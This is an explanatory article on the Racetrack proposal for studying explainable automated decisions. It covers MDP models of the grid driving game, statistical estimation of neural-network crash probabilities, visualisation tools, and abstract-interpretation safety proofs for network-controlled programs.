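# "Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions": the Racetrack proposal by Holger Hermanns and co-authors

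## Racetrack and the proposal of 2020

*Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* is a position paper about how to study neural networks that make decisions, such as when a self-driving car should brake or turn. Its eight authors propose starting with Racetrack, a driving game played on squared paper. The game fits into a small mathematical model, so researchers can measure how often a network trained on it crashes, and in some cases prove that it will reach the goal. The authors would then add, one at a time, the parts of real driving that the game leaves out.

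Eight researchers wrote the paper: Christel Baier, David Groß and Stefan Gumhold of TU Dresden; Timo Gros, Holger Hermanns, Jörg Hoffmann and Michaela Klauck of Saarland University; and Maria Christakis of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. They are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what, and Hoffmann is the corresponding author. Hermanns gave an invited talk under the same title at SETTA 2020, a symposium on dependable software engineering, according to CPEC's *Research on Perspicuous Automated Decisions*. CPEC is the Center for Perspicuous Computing, a research centre that works on making computer systems understandable to the people who deal with them. Five of its projects took up the game, an opportunity the centre had not originally planned for, according to CPEC's *Racetrack*.

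The authors wrote the paper for TAILOR 2020, a workshop on trustworthy AI held online on 4 and 5 September 2020 as part of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Springer published it in 2021 on pages 83 to 90 of the workshop's volume of revised papers. The authors revised the paper after the workshop, since its description of automated driving relies on a report that the Wissenschaftsrat, Germany's science council, issued in October 2020. CPEC called it "our position paper" in *Paper Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions at TAILOR 2020* (2021). The label fits because the paper surveys experiments that the group described in more detail elsewhere and argues for a programme of research.

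### States, actions and chance

The programme is based on the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. An MDP has a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of actions. For every action *a* available in a state *s*, it gives a probability distribution T(*s*, *a*) over possible next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the process reached that state.

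An MDP leaves open which action to take. A policy is a rule π that picks an action π(*s*) in each state *s*. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over its successors, T(*s*, π(*s*)).

One can use the MDP to compute how well the best possible driver would do, and the Markov chain to compute how well a particular driver does. In the work of Baier and colleagues, the driver is a neural network that takes a description of the current state and returns an action. One can form the chain by running the network on states and recording the actions returned, without understanding the network's inner workings.

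### From a pencil game to a benchmark

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game for two or more players. They draw a track on squared paper and take turns moving their cars from one grid point to another. A car may repeat its last move or change it by one square in either direction, so it has inertia, and a player who takes a bend too fast cannot slow down in time. Martin Gardner presented the game to American readers in his "Mathematical Games" column in Scientific American in January 1973. He had learned it from Jürg Nievergelt, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who had come across it on a trip to Switzerland.

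Barto, Bradtke and Singh introduced the game to AI research in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming* (1995). Dynamic programming finds good policies by working out the value of each state from the values of its possible successors. They introduced an algorithm that does this while the system is acting, and the tracks they drew for it are still in use. The larger of their two L-shaped tracks has 30 by 33 cells. Their version has a single car whose steering is partly random, which makes the game an MDP. Other planning researchers then compared their own algorithms on it, so by 2020 the game already had a history as a benchmark outside neural network research.

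### The model in full

The exact rules come from Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in "Deep Statistical Model Checking"*. A track is a rectangular grid whose cells are free, wall, start or goal. The state of the car consists of its position (x, y) and its velocity (dx, dy), all whole numbers, plus two yes-or-no entries for whether it has crashed and whether it has reached the goal. At each step the policy chooses an acceleration (ax, ay), where each part is −1, 0 or 1. That makes nine actions. The car first updates its velocity and then moves by the new velocity:

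- dx′ = dx + ax and dy′ = dy + ay
- x′ = x + dx′ and y′ = y + dy′

Racetrack models a slippery road with noise, meaning that the acceleration fails with a fixed probability and the car keeps its old velocity. This probability varies between studies. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2020) assumes a wet road with 10% noise, and the example below uses 20%.

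A car moving several cells at once could jump over a wall, so the model also checks the cells in between. If the car moves straight along a row or column, the check covers every cell on the way. For any other move, the check takes as many equal steps as the larger of |dx′| and |dy′| and rounds each intermediate point to the nearest cell. The car crashes if one of these cells is a wall or if the move ends outside the grid.

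Suppose a car is at (5, 5) with velocity (2, 0) and the policy chooses the acceleration (1, 1). With probability 0.8, the acceleration works, the velocity becomes (3, 1), and the car heads for (8, 6). The larger component of the velocity is 3, so the move has three steps, each one cell to the right and a third of a cell up. The intermediate points (6, 5⅓) and (7, 5⅔) round to (6, 5) and (7, 6), and the car passes through both cells. With probability 0.2, the acceleration fails, the velocity stays at (2, 0), and the car passes through (6, 5) and ends the move at (7, 5).

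If there is a wall at (7, 6), the chosen action crashes the car unless a slip occurs, so the probability of a crash on this step from this state is 0.8. An observer who saw one lucky run would learn very little about the policy.

Noise usually does harm, though, because braking takes several steps. A car travelling at three cells per step must brake successfully three times to stop, covering 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells. If it has exactly three free cells before a wall and no room to swerve, all three attempts must succeed. At 20% noise, the chance of that is 0.8³, or about 51%. A good policy therefore has to slow the car well before this would be necessary without noise, and how early depends on the noise level.

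How the path is traced affects what counts as a crash, and therefore what a proof about a Racetrack policy covers. The original version of the benchmark took the number of steps from dx′ alone. A car moving by (1, 3) from (5, 5) would then touch only its start and its end at (6, 8), so it could pass over a wall at (5, 6) without crashing. Gros and colleagues replaced that rule because it gave "counterintuitive results". Their own rule also has quirks, such as letting a car moving by (1, 1) pass between two wall cells that meet at a corner.

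The group encodes Racetrack in JANI, a format for formal models that, according to CPEC's *Racetrack Variants*, most state-of-the-art model checkers support. A model checker is a program that takes a model and a property, such as "the car eventually crashes", and computes whether the property holds or how probable it is. The JANI version of Racetrack consists of two automata, machines that move between locations along edges. One stores the car's position and velocity and has an edge for each of the nine accelerations. After every move it sends the start and end coordinates to the other, which traces the path and returns "valid", "crash" or "goal". The car may move again after "valid", but the run ends after "crash" or "goal". Tracks differ only in the array of cells, so a researcher can change the track without changing the rest of the model.

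### Why start here

Baier and colleagues divide automated driving into three stages. The first, perception, turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings. The second recognises what other road users intend, predicts their behaviour and assesses the risks. The third, the decision, involves choosing a manoeuvre, planning the trajectory and steering the car along it. Researchers were already trying neural networks in all three stages and had made the most progress in perception and prediction.

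The paper addresses only the last stage, decision-making. Hermanns and his co-authors point out that once the risks have been assessed, the whole situation can be treated as an MDP, "albeit dauntingly large", whose probabilities come from the risk assessment. This gives people who verify software a precise model to work on. It also means that the proposal takes perception for granted, because a Racetrack network receives the car's position and speed as exact numbers and does not have to find pedestrians in camera images.

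No one can write down the full MDP of a car in dense traffic, so some simplification is unavoidable. Modelers usually divide continuous time, space and speed into steps, replace nonlinear relationships with linear ones, and drop irrelevant details such as the temperature of the fuel in the tank. Racetrack simplifies much further. Its world is a flat grid of cells that are either blocked or free, and all of it is visible from above. Nothing but the car moves, the weather never changes, and the car never runs out of fuel.

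Hermanns and his co-authors claim that Racetrack offers four advantages in exchange for its simplifications. First, it gives researchers a common formal ground. Everyone who studies a network on Racetrack means the same thing by a state, an action and a crash, so their results are comparable. Second, it scales easily, since replacing every cell with a block of four turns a 30 by 33 track into a 60 by 66 track of the same shape. Third, it is extensible, because researchers can undo each simplification. Fourth, it is public, with a website that offers example tracks and tools for generating models, training networks on them and analysing the result. Extensibility is the most important of the four, since the other three alone would make Racetrack only a convenient game.

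The paper then describes the group's earlier work with Racetrack. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) used simulated runs to estimate how likely a trained network is to reach the goal. A tool called TraceVis displays such runs in three dimensions, and a further project tried to prove the safety of a program that takes its steering decisions from a network. All of this work concerns what a network does and how safe it is. The paper lists explainability, along with dependability and robustness, among the qualities that society should demand of automated decisions, but Baier and colleagues never define it or say how to measure it. A map of the places where a network tends to crash helps an engineer, but the paper leaves open whether it explains any single decision.

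### The road map

The plan for getting from the game to something like driving has seven steps, each of which removes a simplification.

| Step | What basic Racetrack assumes | What changes in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource consumption | Fuel never runs out | The state also records the fuel left |
| Varying road and weather conditions | The same noise everywhere | Noise depends on the surface or the weather |
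| Moving obstacles | The car is alone | The state includes the other vehicles |
| Fine discretisation | Large cells | Many more positions and velocities |
| Continuous dynamics | Jumps between whole-number positions | Infinitely many states |
| Ego-perspective | A view of the whole map from above | The network receives only what lies near the car |
| Incomplete information | Everything relevant is known | The network acts on partial knowledge |

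When they wrote the paper, Baier and colleagues were working on the first three. They had built versions with tarmac, sand and ice, with different engines, and with fuel tanks of different sizes. They were developing a lane-changing game set in traffic that also limits visibility.

Hermanns and his co-authors write that Racetrack "can readily be extended with all of these aspects". This is plausible for writing the models, but some extensions make the analysis much harder than others. Adding fuel, road surfaces, traffic or a finer grid still leaves a finite MDP, although it can become enormous. A single other car roughly squares the number of combinations of position and velocity. Continuous dynamics remove the finite list of states that exhaustive methods need, which leaves simulation as the obvious tool. A network with a restricted view can still be simulated, because the model contains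 the full state. But the best possible policy, against which the network is judged, becomes far harder to compute, since a good driver would have to remember or guess what is out of sight.

### The toy objection

Baier and colleagues acknowledge that Racetrack, in which a dot hops across squared paper, is "arguably very far away from the true challenges of automated driving" and, near the end, call it "in itself a toy example". They argue that research should proceed bottom-up, starting with a problem that one can fully control and adding realism only as the methods prove able to handle it. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros and colleagues nevertheless expect the family of models to end up "encompassing the scope of autonomous driving".

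A method of analysis that cannot tell a safe Racetrack policy from a dangerous one is unlikely to do so in traffic, which presents the same difficulty and others. Racetrack's small models also let a model checker calculate the lowest possible crash rate, which nobody knows for a public road. Suppose that a network crashes in 30% of runs from some cell. If even the best policy would crash in 28%, noise accounts for nearly all of the danger and more training will hardly help. If the best policy would crash in 2%, most of the danger comes from the network's decisions.

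Success on Racetrack is harder to generalize to more realistic settings. The bottom-up argument assumes that a method that works on a grid will keep working as the simplifications are removed, and that the faults networks show on Racetrack resemble those they would show in traffic. Both may be true, but the paper contains no test of either, since all its results come from Racetrack. CPEC goes further than the paper and writes that the challenge "can only properly be addressed from the bottom up". Its reason is that foundational research must first find ways to handle a network and a complex environment together. That is a good reason to have small models, but it does not rule out learning as much from realistic simulators or test drives, and CPEC gives no argument for the word "only".

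The proposal also assumes that a formal, executable model of the decision problem exists. The survey *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists such a model as a requirement of deep statistical model checking. Racetrack meets this requirement because its rules are the model. For a real street, somebody has to write the model, including how often a pedestrian steps off the kerb or a lorry changes lanes without signalling, and any crash probability calculated from it will be only as good as those figures. Baier and colleagues count the quality of the abstraction among the main things on which trust in the finished system depends, but their road map only names the details to restore and has no step for checking a richer model against actual traffic.

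## Estimating how often a trained network crashes, 2020–2022

Given a formal model of the driving problem, the simplest way to judge a trained network is to let it drive many times and count the crashes. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) does this and gives the result a known margin of error. Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann and Klauck, who also co-wrote the position paper, developed DSMC with Marcel Steinmetz and presented it in June 2020 in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. They call it a "straightforward extension" of statistical model checking, an established technique that estimates the probability of an event from simulated runs. They added a neural network that makes the decisions during those runs.

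Most methods for verifying neural networks at the time analyzed single decisions. They could show, for instance, that a small change to the input would not change the output. But a car's safety depends on a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made.

### From decisions to probabilities

A DSMC run starts from a chosen position and velocity and repeats these steps:

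1. The simulator passes the current state to the network.
2. The network returns an action, here one of the nine accelerations.
3. The simulator draws the outcome at random from the model's probabilities for that state and action.

Each run ends when the car crashes or reaches the goal, or after 10,000 steps. The simulator then starts again from the same state, and the share of runs with a given outcome is the estimate of that outcome's probability.

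DSMC generates only the states that the car visits, rather than the whole Markov chain that the network's choices produce. It uses only the network's outputs, so the same procedure would also work for a completely different kind of decision rule.

The group measured crash probability, the chance that the car ever crashes, and goal probability, the chance that it reaches the goal without crashing first. Goal probability is the stricter test, because a car that stands still or drives in circles never crashes. If a network has a crash probability of 10% and a goal probability of 70%, the car gets stuck in the remaining 20% of runs.

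In some models, certain actions are available only in certain states. A network controlling a lift might order the doors to open between floors, which the model does not allow. The group calls this stalling. They added a special state to the model, which the run enters and cannot leave once the network picks an unavailable action. They can then estimate the probability of stalling in the same way as that of a crash. Switching to the network's highest-ranked available action instead would have hidden a fault in the network. Stalling cannot happen in Racetrack, where all nine accelerations are available whenever the car may move.

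### The margin of error

The group required each estimate to have a probability below 0.05 of being off by more than 0.01. If DSMC gives a goal probability of 0.83, for example, one can be 95% confident that the true value in the model lies between 0.82 and 0.84.

A standard bound gives an idea of how many runs this takes. After *n* independent runs, the chance of an error of at least ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05, with ε = 0.01, gives

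n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445.

This worst-case number of runs is enough whatever the true probability is. The group's experiments used different numbers of runs for different cells, because outcomes that vary little need fewer. By the usual normal approximation, an event with a probability of 0.5 needs about 9,600 runs for the same margin, while an event with a probability of 0.99 needs about 380.

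The guarantee applies to each estimate separately. The smallest track in the experiments has 233 free cells, so a map with one estimate per cell could easily contain ten estimates that are off by more than 0.01. Such errors matter little when the differences between cells are large, but the heat maps that Baier and colleagues reproduce use one colour for goal probabilities above 0.998 and another for those between 0.99 and 0.998, a finer distinction than the stated guarantee supports.

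### Computing the best possible driver

To find the best result that any driver could achieve, the group used probabilistic model checking, which computes the highest or lowest probability of an event over all policies. For goal probability, it assigns the value 1 to goal states and 0 to crashed ones, and then repeatedly updates every other state:

V(s) ← maximum over all actions a of Σ T(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)

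The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Once the values settle, V(s) is the probability that the best possible driver reaches the goal from s. This method, called value iteration, needs the full list of states, and each added variable multiplies the number of states. Statistical model checking needs memory only for the current run, but it can assess only one policy at a time. The group therefore simulated the network and, where the map was small enough, computed the optimum exhaustively.

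### What the heat maps showed

The networks in these experiments were small, with fewer than 6,000 adjustable parameters each. They took 15 whole numbers as input: the car's position and velocity, its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, its horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, and the sum of those two distances. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and nine outputs, one per acceleration.

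The group trained the networks with deep Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which a network learns to predict how much reward will follow each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, a crash deducted between 20 and 50, and each step of delay reduced the value of a later reward by 1%. The group chose these numbers by experiment, after finding that cars stood still or drove in circles when penalties were heavier and crashed quickly when they were lighter.

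Training of this kind can favour a dangerous policy. Suppose a slow route always reaches the goal in 40 steps, while a fast one takes 20 steps but ends in a crash 10% of the time. The slow route is worth about 100 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67 points. Even at the highest crash penalty, the fast one is worth about 0.9 × 100 × 0.99²⁰ − 0.1 × 50 ≈ 69 points, so training favours it. Measuring crash probability separately shows the difference in risk.

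For each of three maps, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring, the group took the network that had earned the highest return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less). They estimated its crash probability from every cell, with the car starting at rest and 20% noise, and coloured the map accordingly. On Barto-small the probabilities were mostly below 0.1, though higher in the left turn before the goal. On Barto-big and Ring they exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the track, so even the networks with the highest return were very unsafe there. The estimates may also miss some dangers, since a car that arrives at a cell at speed may crash where one starting from rest would not.

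Noise might account for some of these crashes, and comparing the network with the best possible driver can test that. In a stress test on Barto-big, the group raised the noise from the 20% used in training to 50%. Even the best possible driver did not always reach the goal then. The network matched it only near the goal line and did clearly worse elsewhere, so noise alone cannot explain its failures. However, value iteration finds the best driver for 50% noise, and the network had never experienced that much, so a network trained at 50% might have come closer.

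Two further experiments concern faults that do not show up in the learning curve, which plots average return during training. On Barto-big, the return was slightly higher after 90,000 training episodes than after 70,000, so an engineer would normally keep the later network. Its overall goal probability was also higher, but in an area near the start of the track, the goal probability had dropped below 0.25.

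On the Ring map, a car can reach the goal by two routes. When every training episode began on the starting line, the network learned nothing useful about the top part of the map. It had happened to find the goal along the bottom route first, and training then reinforced that route. Starting each episode from a random cell avoided this problem. It also sped up learning, because some episodes began close to the goal. In one comparison, a network trained from the starting line first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, while one trained from random cells reached it almost immediately.

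The group chose Ring because the effect was most striking there, so the experiment is evidence that such gaps occur, but not that they are common. Whether a gap matters also depends on the intended use. For example, a car that always starts on the line and stays on the bottom route will never need the top one.

### Larger maps and slower networks

In 2022 the group tested how the amount of computation DSMC needs grows with the size of the map. They replaced each cell of Barto-big with a block of N × N cells, for N up to 5, and trained five networks for each size. The largest model had almost 150 million states. DSMC does not have to visit them all, so this number mainly shows how many states an exhaustive method would have to check.

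The group found that the average time for analysing one starting cell grew linearly. The number of runs per cell hardly increased, but each run took longer because the car had more cells to cross. The time for a complete heat map grows much faster, since at N = 5 there are 25 times as many starting cells. The whole study used 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. The runs are independent, so they can be spread over as many machines as are available.

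The quality of the network had a large effect on how long the analysis took, in what the group calls an easy-hard-easy pattern. Barely trained networks almost always crash, and quickly, while well-trained ones nearly always reach the goal, so both need only a few runs. Partly trained networks sometimes crash and sometimes succeed, which makes their probabilities the hardest to estimate and is a drawback for an engineer who wants to check a network during training. The same pattern appears within a single map. At N = 3, parts of the track took more than ten times as long to analyse for a bad network as for a good one, but near the starting line, where the bad network rarely succeeded, it was quicker to analyse than the good one.

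All these measurements used one track shape and one small type of network. Calling the network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds, which the group considered negligible, but larger networks can be far slower. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) compares statistical model checking of a simulation with and without a language model controlling one of its agents. Both versions needed only 20 runs, which took about 2 seconds in total without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it, or more than seven minutes per run.

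### Following whole trajectories

A heat map shows where unsuccessful drives begin, but the car may hit a wall far from there. Gros, Hoffmann, Klauck and Steinmetz therefore built the TraceVis viewer with David Groß and Stefan Gumhold. The user picks a starting position and velocity, and the height of the boxes along the walls shows the probability of crashing at each point, according to the project's page *TraceVis*. The viewer also covers nonzero starting velocities, which the original heat maps omit.

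TraceVis also shows the runs themselves. Noise produces many runs from the same start, so the tool groups them by the cell where they end, with successful runs in blue and crashes in orange or red. It can merge them into arcs whose height shows how often the car took each path. Another view uses height for time, which separates fast routes from slow ones. With these views, an engineer might see that most crashes from a certain cell happen at the second bend, then look at individual runs to find out how the car got there.

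### Whether this makes decisions explainable

The position paper leaves the meaning of "explainable" open, but people who ask for an explanation of a decision usually want to know why the network chose one action over another, which DSMC cannot show. Two networks could pick the same action in every state, one because it responds to the distance to the wall and the other because it has memorised the map. Both would produce the same Markov chain, and therefore the same probabilities, heat maps and trajectories.

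An engineer investigating a crash wants to know whether a bad decision or bad luck caused it. Baier and colleagues name this as one of the uses of TraceVis, and on small maps the engineer can answer the question exactly by using the optimum. Let V*(s) be the best achievable goal probability from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be that probability once the driver has chosen action a but chance has not yet determined the result. Choosing a lowers the probability by V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is zero for the best action. Any further change before the next decision is due to luck.

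Suppose the best achievable goal probability is 0.95 and the network accelerates towards a wall. The car survives only if the acceleration fails, which has a probability of 0.2, and it would then still have a 0.95 chance of reaching the goal. Q* is therefore 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. If the car crashes, the decision accounts for 0.76 of the lost 0.95 and bad luck for the other 0.19. If the network had chosen the best action and the car had crashed because the acceleration failed, the entire loss would have been bad luck.

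In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues tested whether a later visualization tool, built for a version of Racetrack with traffic, helps people tell apart avoidable accidents, accidents due to noise and near misses that ended well by luck, among other things. Half of 68 students used the full tool and half saw only the plain trajectories. When the students classified situations chosen for them, the group with the tool did better on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When they had to find examples themselves, the tool group gave about 15% more correct answers and explained them better, and these differences were significant at the 99% level.

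Part of that advantage probably comes from faster searching, because the tool marked critical situations in red and the plain version did not. Still, the study gives "explainable" a testable meaning: people can correctly identify the kind of failure they are seeing. Gros and colleagues note that their tool shows the policy "from the outside". It can help a student recognise an avoidable accident, but it does not show why the network failed to avoid it.

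The Ring experiment comes closer to giving a reason, because the researchers found out why the network failed in the top part of the map. But they did so by examining the training, after using the heat map to decide where to look. In 2022 members of the group also built a tool that displays the network's predicted reward for each of the nine accelerations. Users can see whether a decision was clear or close, which neither DSMC nor TraceVis shows. But the predictions can be badly wrong. Rewards in that project lay between −100 and 100, yet some networks predicted values below −1,500.

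On balance, these tools help explain crashes much more than they explain decisions. They are valuable to someone who has to approve or improve a network, but a passenger who asks why the car turned left would learn very little from them.

### What simulation cannot settle

DSMC needs a formal model and a network that takes the model's states as input. A network that steers by camera would need an extra component to turn each state into a realistic image, which the group left to future work. The result would then depend on the quality of both the images and the model.

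Rare events are hard to estimate even when the model is perfect. With a margin of 0.01, DSMC cannot distinguish a network that crashes once in 10,000 drives from one that never crashes. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value would take nearly four million runs from a single starting state. If a network completes 18,445 runs without a crash, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its crash probability is below about 1 in 6,000. More crash-free runs would lower this bound but never to zero, so ruling out crashes requires a method that covers every possible run.

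## Proving that a program steered by a network is safe, 2021

Members of the group were already working on such a method when Baier and colleagues previewed it, as a submission, in the position paper. Christakis, Eniser, Hermanns, Hoffmann and four colleagues presented the finished work, *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, in July 2021 at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a conference on checking software and hardware by machine. They took a C program that moves the Racetrack car and calls a neural network to choose each acceleration. For every starting cell, they tried to prove that the car reaches the goal without crashing.

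### Why both parts have to be analysed together

Anyone who analyses the program alone has to assume that the network might return any acceleration in any state, including one that sends the car into a wall. This assumption makes safety practically impossible to prove.

Analysing the network alone has the opposite problem, because any input must be treated as possible. This analysis can still prove useful facts. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a network that must not choose a certain action when an obstacle is near. But whether a car hits the obstacle also depends on its speed, which results from the network's earlier choices and what the program did with them.

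Other researchers had already verified networks inside mathematical models, such as systems of differential equations. Christakis and colleagues analyzed the program itself, including its loops and arrays. They present their approach as a general method for programs that call neural networks, with Racetrack as the test case.

### Calculating with sets

The method uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. These sets include every value that can occur in a real run, and possibly others, so anything proved for all the values in them holds for every real run.

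Suppose a car on a straight track is either at cell 2 with speed 1 or at cell 4 with speed 0. An interval analysis records the position as [2, 4] and the speed as [0, 1]. If the network can keep the speed or raise it by 1, the new speed lies in [0, 2] and the new position in [2, 6]. This proves that the car cannot hit a wall at cell 7 in this step.

A wall at cell 6 would cause a false alarm. The car can't get past cell 5, but the intervals don't record that a car at cell 4 must be standing still. The analysis therefore includes a car leaving cell 4 at speed 2.

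For a loop, the analysis repeats the calculation and adds the states from each pass to those it already has. It stops when another pass adds nothing new. The final set is an invariant, meaning that it covers every state the car can be in at that point of the loop.

### How the two analyses exchange results

The team combined an existing tool for analysing programs, Crab, with two for analysing neural networks, DeepSymbol and Eran. The network tools were designed to check whether small changes to an input, such as a picture, can change a network's answer. They do this by calculating the possible outputs for a whole set of inputs, which the Racetrack proof also requires.

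Each time the program calls the network, the combined analysis goes through these steps:

1. Crab works out which states the car could be in.
2. The tool converts these states into a set of network inputs.
3. DeepSymbol or Eran calculates a range for each of the network's nine outputs.
4. The tool converts the ranges into a set of accelerations that the network might choose.
5. Crab moves the car with these accelerations only, checks for walls and the goal, and continues with the new states.

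The exchange repeats until the loop's invariant stops changing. The set of accelerations in step 4 includes every one that the network would choose, and possibly others.

Converting sets between the tools can make a proof fail. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a network with moves numbered 0 to 7. Suppose the network analysis finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. If the program analysis can store only a single interval, it records [1, 7], which adds the five moves in between. One of these might lead into a wall, and the proof would fail because of a move the network never makes. This happened with the Racetrack programs, so the team switched Crab to a domain called Boxes, which can store combinations of intervals such as "1 or 7".

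Arrays caused a similar problem. The program stores the map in an array, and an analysis that merges the entries loses the information about which cells are walls. The team added a special rule for arrays that never change once filled. Under this rule, the analysis lists every position the program might read and looks up the value at each one. In their example, an array holds the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the program reads one of the first seven entries. The rule gives a range of 0 to 8, which proves that the value read is below 13. An analysis that treated the array as one block would include 13 in the range.

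### The test programs

The Racetrack program has about 400 lines of C and runs for at most 50 steps. The team used the same three maps as in the simulation work but trained new networks on them. They rated each network by its average reward over 100 runs from random starting states. Good networks earned more than 70% of the maximum, moderate ones about 50% and poor ones about 30%.

They made the task harder with two kinds of noise, which they tested separately:

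- **Environment noise:** the chosen acceleration may fail, as on a slippery road. The analysis considers both possibilities at every step where noise is active, so 50 steps could produce up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different runs from one cell.
- **Network noise:** the network may choose any acceleration to which it could give a confidence above 0.25, even if another has a higher value. The nine confidences add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.25 in any single state.

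Some programs also had a lookahead function. Before each move, these programs called the network one or three more times to simulate the next few steps. If the simulation showed a crash, the program reversed the direction of the chosen acceleration. The different settings produced 26 variants.

The team coloured each starting cell according to what the analysis had proved:

| Colour | What the analysis proved |
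| --- | --- |
| Green | The car reaches the goal without crashing |
| Blue | The car doesn't crash within 50 steps, but may not reach the goal |
| Red | Neither |

A red cell means only that the analysis could not rule out a crash, either because one is possible or because the sets became too large. A red cell may therefore be safe. The project page *Safety Verification* describes red cells as those from which the car crashes into walls, which overstates the result.

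### How many cells the team could prove safe

Crab alone could not prove any starting cell safe on any map, even with its most precise settings. Adding the network analysis turned most cells green when the networks were good and the environment noise was at its lowest. The table gives the number of green cells and the total running time for each map. The percentages are out of the free cells on the printed maps.

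| Map and noise | Green with DeepSymbol | Time | Green with Eran | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barto-small, environment | 216 of 233 (93%) | 1 h 21 min | 214 (92%) | 43 min |
| Barto-big, environment | 455 of 549 (83%) | 3 h 53 min | 459 (84%) | 3 h 26 min |
| Ring, environment | 499 of about 690 (72%) | 2 h 58 min | 485 (70%) | 4 h 38 min |
| Barto-small, network | 170 of 233 (73%) | 1 h 26 min | 181 (78%) | 46 min |
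| Barto-big, network | 109 of 549 (20%) | 2 h 53 min | 131 (24%) | 3 h 00 min |
| Ring, network | 195 of about 690 (28%) | 2 h 01 min | 203 (29%) | 3 h 22 min |

These times are for a 48-core machine that analysed many cells at once. A single cell took between 8 and 19 minutes on average.

Neither network tool was better throughout. Eran was almost twice as fast as DeepSymbol on Barto-small but slower on Ring. With environment noise on Ring, Eran proved fewer cells green but found 71 blue cells, compared with 6 for DeepSymbol, so it ruled out crashes within 50 steps for 556 cells rather than 505. Christakis and colleagues suggest running several network tools in parallel and combining their results.

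The type of noise mattered much more than the tool. On Barto-big, the share of green cells fell from 83% with environment noise to 20% with network noise. The experiment doesn't show how much of this drop comes from cars that could really crash and how much from lost precision.

Program verifiers still perform poorly on standalone neural networks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), eight verifiers solved an average of 11% of a benchmark of neural network code, and about 3% of their verdicts were wrong.

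### Better training makes proofs easier

The team could prove fewer cells safe with moderate networks than with good ones, and fewer still with poor ones. One likely reason is that weaker networks actually crash more often. Another is that their choices may be more erratic, which would make the sets of possible states grow faster. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Barto-big was an odd exception, where the poor network produced more blue cells than the moderate one. Christakis and colleagues suspect the training caused this, because it penalised crashing more than getting stuck. A network might therefore learn to avoid walls before it learns to reach the goal.

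Lookahead had mixed effects. With a moderate network on Barto-small, it let the team prove some cells safe that they could not prove safe without it. But they could not prove a few cells safe with three extra network calls that they had proved safe with one, because the program had become harder to analyse. The average time per cell rose from 28 minutes without lookahead to 72 minutes with one extra call and 107 minutes with three.

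The network analysis took about 12 minutes per cell both without lookahead and with three extra calls, but its share of the total time fell from 45% to 11%. Nearly all of the additional time went into analysing the program, so faster network tools would have helped little with the longer runs.

### What a green cell guarantees

From a green cell, every run the program allows ends at the goal, whatever noise occurs. This guarantee holds despite the 50-step limit, because the run is over once the car reaches the goal. The limit weakens the guarantee for blue cells, since a car still driving after 50 steps could crash on the next one. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer later developed a method for proving safety without a time limit.

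The biggest limitation is that the team switched off environment noise near obstacles. At the lowest noise level, used for the figures above, accelerations could not fail within three cells of an obstacle. At the highest level they could not fail within one cell, and the team proved fewer cells safe. They didn't try noise everywhere, because they expected that they then couldn't prove any starting cell safe.

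The analysis considers every possible effect of noise, regardless of its probability. Once the car is moving, every later acceleration could fail, including every attempt to brake or turn. The car would then continue in a straight line until it hit a wall or crossed the goal. With a 20% chance of failure at each step, ten failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 10 million, but a proof that covers all runs has to include them.

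Switching the noise off near walls avoids this problem, but it also removes slips where they are most dangerous. On the Ring map, most of the track along the two sides is five cells wide between walls. Every cell there is within three cells of a wall, so the car never slips there at the lowest noise level. The authors say this noise is meant to make verification harder rather than to be realistic. The share of green cells therefore does not measure how much of the track would be safe on a slippery road.

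The proof also depends on the tools being correct. The program stores positions and speeds as whole numbers, but the network calculates with floating-point numbers, which computers round. According to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), many network verifiers model this rounding inaccurately and can therefore accept false proofs.

### Proofs compared with estimates

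A proof has the clearest advantage over an estimate when crashes are rare. A green cell means that even rare crashes are impossible under the program's assumptions, which simulation can never establish. The proof works on the C program itself, so it doesn't need a separate formal model such as the JANI version of Racetrack.

When a proof fails, however, an estimate is far more informative. A cell is red whether the car crashes from it in half of all runs or once in 10 million. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* makes the same point about proofs for single network decisions: when a property can be violated, an estimate shows how often it is violated, while a failed proof shows only that the network cannot be verified. The estimate also handles realistic noise near walls, because it weights unlikely series of slips by their probability.

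For an engineer, the two methods work well together. Simulation can start with the red cells, where a single crash would show that the danger is real. If thousands of runs produce no crash, the analysis may have been too imprecise, and a different network tool might succeed.

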